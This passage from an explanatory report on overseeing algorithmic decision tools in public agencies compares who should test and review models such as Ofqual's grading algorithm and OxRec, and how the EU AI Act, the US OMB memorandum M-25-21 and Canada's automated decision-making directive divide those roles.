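| Regulator | Broad, but thin on any one model | Legal powers to demand records | Usually high | Varies, and often slow |
| Independent auditor | Strong on methods | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who pays | Usually none |
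| Journalists and academics | Varies, sometimes excellent | Whatever they can obtain | High | None, except through publicity |

Knowledgeable, independent reviewers can do little without access to the system. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual would normally have checked such a system, but here it was running it. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reports that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement. The external advisory group that Ofqual set up had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

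Access and independence may still not be enough. The Dutch justice inspectorate had both when it found the faults in OxRec, but the probation service was slow to pause the tool.

It therefore makes sense to divide the work. The vendor can test first, because it can fix faults most cheaply. The agency can then repeat the tests on its own cases, and someone independent of both the vendor and the project's manager can check the results. A named official in the agency needs the power to stop the model immediately.

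### Why one team should not do everything

Before a test, someone has to decide what counts as a pass. That decision is partly a value judgement, for example about how many wrongful investigations a city will tolerate, so it belongs with people who answer to the public. Running the test takes technical skill, and whoever approves the result has to be willing to reject the model even after the agency has spent years and a lot of money on it.

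A team that does all three can choose the criterion its model happens to meet. Suppose a poor model has a 10% chance of passing any given one of five measures by luck. If the measures are independent, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least one, and a team that picks the measure after seeing the results can choose that one. Real measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 10%. This can happen without dishonesty. Epic's definition of sepsis was defensible, and it also made the model perform better than Michigan's definition did.

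Separating the tasks has drawbacks. Testers know which criteria are practical, for example whether the agency has enough cases to measure a detection rate precisely, so they should advise on the criteria before the test begins. A small agency that doesn't have enough staff for separate teams could exchange testers with a neighbouring agency, or at least publish its criteria beforehand so that outsiders can see whether they changed.

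### Green's two-stage proposal

Before an agency could adopt a model, Green would require it to justify the model in a written report and then get the public or a democratically accountable body to approve the report.

The report starts with whether the agency should use the model at all. Green would ban some uses however accurate the model is, and notes that many academics and campaigners put facial recognition and predictive policing in this group. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the model, given the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion, a trustworthy model can do most or all of the work. If it needs a lot and the model is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the other two cases, people also decide alone unless research shows that the model improves their decisions.

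Bail decisions need discretion, so even a trustworthy tool would have to pass this last test. In Dane County's trial, the tool produced no significant improvement in the commissioner's decisions, so that evidence would not have justified adopting it under Green's rule.

The agency must also show that people can carry out the oversight it proposes. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, followed by laboratory studies with practitioners. The agency should presume that human oversight will fail unless the evidence shows otherwise, and should plan how to track overrides after launch. In 2022, Green found no policy that required pre-deployment tests of people working with a model.

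For the second stage, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Each department publishes a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, take comments and respond to them, as US agencies do with new regulations.

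The proposal makes it harder for leaders to blame a caseworker for a model they chose. However, laboratory studies can show whether practitioners catch errors but not whether fewer children are injured, so they are weaker evidence than a trial in regular use. Councillors may struggle to judge technical results, and a majority could approve a model whose errors fall mainly on a minority. Councillors are better placed to decide which errors are tolerable, so it would help to involve them before testing, while the criteria are still open, as well as at the end. Their decision would also have to bind the agency, unlike that of Amsterdam's Participation Council, which objected before the pilot but could only advise.

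### Laux's six principles

Laux agrees with Green that the solution lies in institutions, but he also worries that the overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because democracies build distrust into their rules, for example through fixed terms of office and independent courts. Laux derives six principles of "institutionalised distrust" from this idea. The table illustrates how they could apply to testers and reviewers, though these applications are not Laux's own.

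| Principle | Tester | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Shows that the test can find known faults | Shows that the method can detect a harm large enough to matter |
| Periodical mandates | The agency changes its outside testers every few years | Serves a fixed term and does not depend on the agency for renewal |
| Collective decisions | Several people judge the results | A panel with varied expertise agrees the findings |
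| Limited competence of institutions | Runs the test but does not approve the launch | Can order a pause but does not redesign the model |
| Justiciability and accountability | The vendor and the people affected can challenge the result | People can complain, obtain a review and appeal |
| Transparency | Publishes criteria, model version and results, including failures | Publishes methods and findings, with the agency's response |

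The principles can conflict. Changing auditors regularly makes them less likely to please a client to win the next contract, but new auditors need time to learn the system. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

He also notes that two people are usually too few to gain from pooling their judgement. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of correctly judging whether a model is fit for use, independently of the others. Two reviewers would disagree in 32% of cases, leaving no majority. A majority of three would be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three trained at the same firm and share its blind spots, the gain could disappear.

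### Can testing become a formality too?

Testing could create the same false sense of security that Green sees in human oversight policies. An agency can commission a lenient audit, file the report and carry on as before. Rotterdam had a script to check for bias but never used it.

The value of a pass depends on how often the test fails unfit models. Suppose 30% of the models that agencies submit are unfit for use. If a demanding test fails 80% of the unfit models and 10% of the fit ones, about 9% of the models that pass are unfit. If the test is a formality that fails 5% of models regardless of quality, the share stays at 30%. Both tests produce the same certificate, but the one from the formality may do harm if it leads staff to check the model less carefully.

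One advantage of testing over a judge's glance at a score is that other people can repeat it. Researchers at Michigan could challenge Epic's results because they had a hospital's records and could compare the model's scores with them. Agencies can make tests easier to repeat by publishing the criteria, data definitions and error rates. They can also check testers' work by giving them a model with planted faults, such as two swapped formulas, and counting how many they find. A regulator could publish how often each auditor fails a model, although a low rate could mean that the auditor's clients have good models rather than that the auditor is lenient.

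None of this resolves Green's deeper objection, that effective oversight can make an unjust system look legitimate. A good test report could make it harder to argue that a welfare office should not score applicants at all. The best reply is to decide first whether to score applicants, as Green proposes, and not to assume that an accurate model settles the question.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. It bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many models used in courts, welfare offices and hospitals. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as welfare and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.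 Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of the Act's rule on risk management, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and keep reviewing them throughout the system's life. The provider must test the system before launch against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

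However, the provider usually sets the thresholds, runs the tests and certifies the result. Among the uses the Act lists, only biometrics can currently require an outside assessor, according to the amending regulation. A city that builds its own welfare model, as Amsterdam did, would be both provider and deployer, so it could do all of this itself.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not define how much of each is enough. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They worry that providers will only add a warning to the instructions,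 and argue that the law should require measures that work. Proving a breach would be hard, because one can rarely tell from a single decision that someone relied too much on the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier also discuss a hiring model whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the ratio is 75%, below the promised 80%. But the provider's threshold is not the legal test for discrimination, so the employer's overseer has to assess discrimination separately. Ten people per group are also far too few to judge the model, because inviting one more woman would have closed the gap.

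Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The original wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, covers public bodies and private providers of public services, but only for the uses that the Act lists. A hospital would therefore usually be exempt if its sepsis model counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The deployer must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. Unlike Green's proposal, Article 27 does not require experimental evidence that the oversight works. The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments and require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template, possibly with an automated tool. These changes will save work but also make it easier to treat the assessment as a form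 to fill in.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after launch. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, but using the template will be voluntary. Deployers must monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. An agency that kept logs for only six months could not check a tool like OxRec, which predicts reoffending over two years.

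The amendments let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards when they need it to detect bias, but the law does not require them to look for bias. Equality bodies and other rights authorities can obtain documents about a system, but under the amended Act they must request them from the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally. They can still ask the agency directly where other laws allow it.

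### US federal agencies

The main US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. They cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. People could disagree about whether this includes a model whose score a caseworker weighs with other facts, but the memorandum lists some uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

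Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect its expected use and complete an impact assessment. If the vendor will not share the model, the agency can query it and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The assessment must include an independent review from within the agency, and an official must accept the remaining risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system for harm, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

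Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. An agency must stop using a system that falls short unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum also makes these officers responsible for promoting AI, so they have a reason to keep systems running. The memorandum does not bind states or counties, which run most of the American courts and child welfare agencies discussed here. As an executive instruction, it is also easier to withdraw than a statute.

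### Canada's directive and its peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The Treasury Board introduced it in 2019 and has since updated it. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

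The directive covers outside testers in more detail than the American or EU rules do. A system at level two or three needs review by at least one qualified expert, who may come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. A level-four system needs at least two. At any of these levels, the department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

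Publication lets outsiders see what worried the experts. But the department chooses those experts and answers the questionnaire that determines the level of review. Peer reviewers can criticise a system but cannot stop it, and reading its documents does not replace running it on past cases.

### Which roles the rules describe

None of these regimes covers military targeting. For civilian models, they describe the three roles in different amounts of detail.

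| | Case decision-maker | Pre-deployment tester | Impact reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Needs competence, training and authority, which the Act leaves undefined | Close rules on the provider's tests, but little independence | Close rules on monitoring performance, vague on effects on people |
| US memorandum | Needs training and suitable oversight arrangements | Must test, with an independent review inside the agency | Must monitor for harm, with methods left to the agency |
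| Canadian directive | Makes the final decision at the two highest levels | Close rules on who may act as peer reviewer, less on what they must test | Must monitor outcomes, but the directive does not say who should do it or how |

All three regimes are vaguest about the impact reviewer's role. They require agencies to watch for problems, but not to estimate what would have happened to people without the model. A model with accurate scores, like Wisconsin's, could pass every such check without helping anyone. A simple addition to the rules would require agencies to choose a comparison group before launch, while they can still withhold the model from some offices or introduce it in stages.
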